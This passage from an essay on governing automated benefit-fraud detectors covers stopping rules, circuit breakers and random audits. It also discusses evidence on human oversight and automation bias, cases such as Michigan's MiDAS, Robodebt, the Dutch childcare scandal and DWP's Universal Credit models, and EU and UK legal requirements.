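The stopping rule would almost certainly halt a system whose fraud findings were wrong as often as Michigan's human-assisted ones within its first week. A detector that works as expected would still trigger the rule by chance every few years, and the agency would lose some time looking for a fault that isn't there.

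The cap matters most when a fault multiplies the number of flags. Michigan's agency treated a fivefold rise in suspected fraud as a success. A cap would have held back the extra flags while someone found out where they came from.

If 13 weeks pass without a stop, the agency raises the cap to 100. It lowers the cap back to 40 after any change to the detector, the letters or the benefit rules, because the earlier audits did not test the changed system.

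The managers who run the detector should not decide whether it stops, because they may have reasons to keep it running. Robodebt's managers had promised savings, and Michigan's agency collected penalties from its own false findings. In this example, the system stops automatically, and restarting it requires written approval from an official outside the fraud unit. That official's budget doesn't depend on the savings, and the official can also stop the system for any other reason. Elected politicians should set the 2% limit in public, because it determines how many innocent people the state is prepared to accuse in order to catch the guilty.

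### Limited powers and an off switch that works

The detector can only open a case. It can't suspend a payment, issue a debt or notify another agency that someone is under suspicion. These limits hold however wrong the model is, even if an outsider has manipulated it. The agency also investigates a few unflagged claims at random, so a fraudster who learns to avoid the detector could still be investigated.

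An operator can give a system more freedom where mistakes are easy to undo. Asking a claimant for a payslip may take her an hour, but suspending her benefit may leave her unable to pay rent, and paying the money later won't reverse an eviction. Paying too readily can also be irreversible. An agency can recover an overpayment from a known claimant over several years, but it will rarely recover one from a thief using a stolen name, as Michigan found in 2020. So it makes sense to hold a new claimant's first payment briefly while checking identity, and to keep paying an established claimant during an investigation.

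Audits take time, so the agency also needs circuit breakers tied to numbers it can check immediately, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. It might stop the detector when weekly flags double, or when more than a quarter of letters go unanswered. Someone could trip a breaker deliberately by filing many odd claims, so the agency has to plan what it will do while the detector is off. Random checks are a reasonable fallback because outsiders can't learn to avoid them.

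Turning a system off completely is hard. When Knight Capital's technicians removed the new code, the losses grew because the old code was causing them. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in 2015 but was still garnishing some people's wages nine years later. The agency can rehearse a shutdown by switching the detector off for a day every few months and having staff check that queued letters, debt collection and tax refund seizures also stop.

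### A live test in Britain

In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

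DWP already reviews claims on a large scale. Its Targeted Case Review programme began in February 2022 with seven agents at one site and had 3,100 by April 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Simple rules select most of the claims and DWP adds some at random, so it has two baselines for judging a new model. In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected. The other 80% were correct, but those claimants still had to send evidence within two weeks, and DWP could suspend their payments if they missed the deadline.

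In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. DWP replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave none of the figures. The reply is consistent with a model influencing who is investigated by choosing whom to review, because review agents who suspect fraud pass the claim to the counter-fraud team.

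Since May 2022, an older DWP model has scored requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. DWP pauses the high-risk requests until a caseworker decides. It mixes them with randomly chosen ones, removes the scores and doesn't tell caseworkers which are which. By comparing the two groups, DWP found that the model was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk. Most of its flags could still be wrong. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good as chance would be wrong about 94% of the requests it flagged.

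DWP's anti-fraud model for Universal Credit has saved little money. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that it directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP doesn't know what the model cost. DWP's fairness assessment found that the model referred older claimants more often, even though those referrals were less likely to be right. It also referred non-UK nationals more often, with about the same accuracy as for UK nationals. Even when accuracy is equal, a group with more referrals will have more honest members who must wait and find documents. DWP could not test for bias by race or sex because too few claimants had answered its optional questionnaire. It plans to retrain the model.

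The National Audit Office's October 2026 report, *DWP's approach to innovation*, found that DWP pilots and refines new methods before expanding them, but could apply good practice more consistently. For the new model, that would mean deciding before the test which results would justify wider use and which would end it.

### The Dutch risk model

DWP says its staff decide everything, which is a common answer to worries about automation. The Dutch tax authority could have said the same about childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a risk classification model trained on correct and incorrect past applications. The model scored each application between 0 and 1, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand.

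One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year. The tax authority had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it no longer needed. Using nationality this way can reinforce itself, because if officials check foreign applicants more often, they will find more of those applicants' mistakes, and a model trained on the results will give foreigners higher scores. DWP's random control cases guard against this because they show how common fraud is among people the model did not select.

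Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials were not told why the model had given an application a high score. An official who sees only the score knows that something is supposed to be wrong but has no specific suspicion to test, so almost any irregularity can seem to confirm the warning.

British caseworkers don't see why a case was selected either. But they also don't know whether the model selected it, and some of their cases are selected at random, so they have less reason to assume guilt.

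The model was only part of the Dutch scandal. The tax authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. For years it read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. The figure of roughly 30,000 wrongly accused parents therefore does not measure the model's mistakes. Officials handled these cases too, but that did not protect the parents from an unfair rule.

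### How well people check a machine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

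People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants in the third did not, perhaps because the childcare scandal had just made them alert to discrimination.

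Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of oversight helps agencies justify faulty algorithms and shift blame to front-line staff. He proposes that agencies show why an algorithm is appropriate and produce evidence that their form of oversight works, then seek public approval before using the algorithm.

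Michigan's record supports him, since 44% of the fraud findings that involved a person were wrong. But many laboratory studies give participants a short, unfamiliar task, and experienced staff with more information can do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a child-welfare hotline whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They knew what the caller had alleged, could look at the family's records and had the authority to disagree with the software. The study covers only one American county, but it examines real decisions.

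Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Adding a reviewer who knows less than the system is therefore risky. A fraud investigator who can call an employer is in a much better position to review a decision than a clerk who sees only the data the system used.

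The order in which reviewers work also matters. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own answer first. Adding an explanation worked less well. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so staff might resist such designs.

In the worked example, investigators would read the file and record a conclusion before seeing the detector's score and its reasons. The agency would also slip in some cases it knows are honest. If investigators start confirming fraud in those, managers will know that the reviews have become a formality. It would be another warning sign if investigators almost never disagreed with the detector, unless audits showed that the detector was almost always right.

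### What appeals measure

Appeals give an agency free information about its mistakes, but a low number of appeals is easy to misread as a sign of few mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 5,000 accusations, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly accused people appeal and 80% of them succeed, the agency can truthfully report that it reversed only 80 accusations, or 1.6%, even though 20% were wrong.

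People have many reasons not to appeal, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that a system makes few errors. The letter may have gone to an old address, the deadline may have passed, or a small debt may be cheaper to pay than to fight. The share of appeals that succeed can overstate the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

The US health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that patients and providers had appealed only about 1% of denials by private Medicare insurers over three years. The insurers reversed 75% of the denials they reconsidered. Reversals were therefore under 1% of all denials, but neither that share nor the 75% reversal rate on appeal is a sound estimate of how many denials were wrong.

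Random audits avoid this problem because they include people who never complained. The US Social Security Administration's inspector general reviewed the cases of 225 randomly selected people whom staff had referred for possible benefit sanctions. The Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* reports that the agency made errors in 168 of the cases, or 75%. An error in handling a case doesn't always change the result, so the share of wrong outcomes may have been lower.

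A lost appeal is weak evidence that a decision was right. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's harsh reading of the childcare benefit law until October 2019. As a result, many parents lost appeals they should have won. But one successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects thousands of cases, as the 2017 tribunal ruling against Robodebt should have done.

The agency in the example therefore records why each appeal succeeded and looks for the same fault in other cases. Each month, it also calls 50 randomly chosen people who did not appeal and asks whether they received and understood the letter. Longer interviews can reveal problems that forms don't cover. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants for the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews. Twenty-two interviews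 are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to identify problems that researchers could count in a larger survey.

### Why agencies withdraw systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand of government decision systems being paused or cancelled, including Robodebt and MiDAS. Eighteen were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. Of the other 43, agencies dropped three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting the system into use, when it could already have harmed people.

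The researchers also counted what had influenced each decision, and most cases had several causes.

| Influence on the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

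Doubts about whether a system worked were the most common influence on decisions to end one, which suggests that evidence of error can persuade governments. But officials often needed outside pressure too. Of the 31 systems withdrawn after use, 17 had drawn critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Nari Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined 40 cases, including some outside government. Campaigns typically went through six phases, sometimes more than once. People discovered the algorithm or its harm, diagnosed the problem, spread the word and talked to the algorithm's owner, who then decided to abandon it and took it out of use. When an agency keeps a system secret, the first two phases are hard for outsiders. In the UK, DWP withholds information from 17 fields in the public record of its advances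 model, on the grounds that fraudsters could use it.

Neither study shows what share of bad systems stay in use. Both looked at withdrawals, and Redden and colleagues searched mainly through public sources and experts, so they were more likely to find systems that had made news. Both counts probably leave out systems that agencies quietly dropped after a failed shadow test, as well as harmful systems that nobody has noticed.

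### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. Providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, must manage risks throughout each system's life. The systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and resistant to outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. A person must be able to override or stop them, and the people overseeing them must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

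As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to delay them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one, on quality management. Until the rest are ready, providers have to judge for themselves what level of accuracy is appropriate. The Act also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so a European system like Robodebt could escape these duties even after 2027.

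The UK instead gave rights to the people affected. Since 5 February 2026, anyone subject to a significant decision that software makes alone, using personal data, has had the right to be told about it, respond, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. An agency could therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer, and the person affected may have no way to tell how long that reviewer spent on the case.

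Huq argues that a 1970s judgment, *Tameside*, can partly fill this gap. It requires officials to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision, and Huq thinks this should include finding out whether an AI system is suitable and reliable. However, courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Many agencies with little evidence would pass that test, though one that had seen its method fail, as Australia's DHS had with averaging, might not.

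A South African court has struck down as unconstitutional the automated vetting of applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income. The government automatically checked applicants' incomes against bank accounts and state databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that these checks could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. People could apply and appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, though this doesn't show how many of the exclusions were wrong.

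In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations invalid, including those that authorised the automatic checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026. The case is important for vetting because the software could produce wrong results without malfunctioning. It applied a bad rule, treating every deposit as income, much like averaging a year's wages.

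### The cost of delay

Critics of such duties say they keep useful systems from people who need them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and only postponed the problem. The concern is serious, because people may die if a good sepsis alert arrives two years late, or if cars that crash less often than human drivers are delayed. Large companies can also afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, so heavy paperwork may protect incumbents without making anyone safer.

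But the argument depends on knowing that the system is useful, and finding that out takes much of the same testing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before an independent test showed that it missed two-thirds of cases. DWP's advances model has saved less than £5 million in three years, so waiting a few months for better evidence would have cost little. In the worked example, the shadow test takes 11 weeks and reinvestigating 1,000 cases takes about 6,000 hours, or less than four years of one person's work, which is very little compared with what Robodebt lost.

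A staged release also shortens the delay, because the operator can begin helping people while it gathers evidence. Regulators could help by requiring less before a small, reversible trial and more before an irreversible decision about millions of people. The critics have a stronger case against duties that produce documents without testing anything. An agency can fill in a long risk assessment and still not know how many of its accusations are wrong. A shorter law requiring random audits and published error rates might protect claimants better and cost less.
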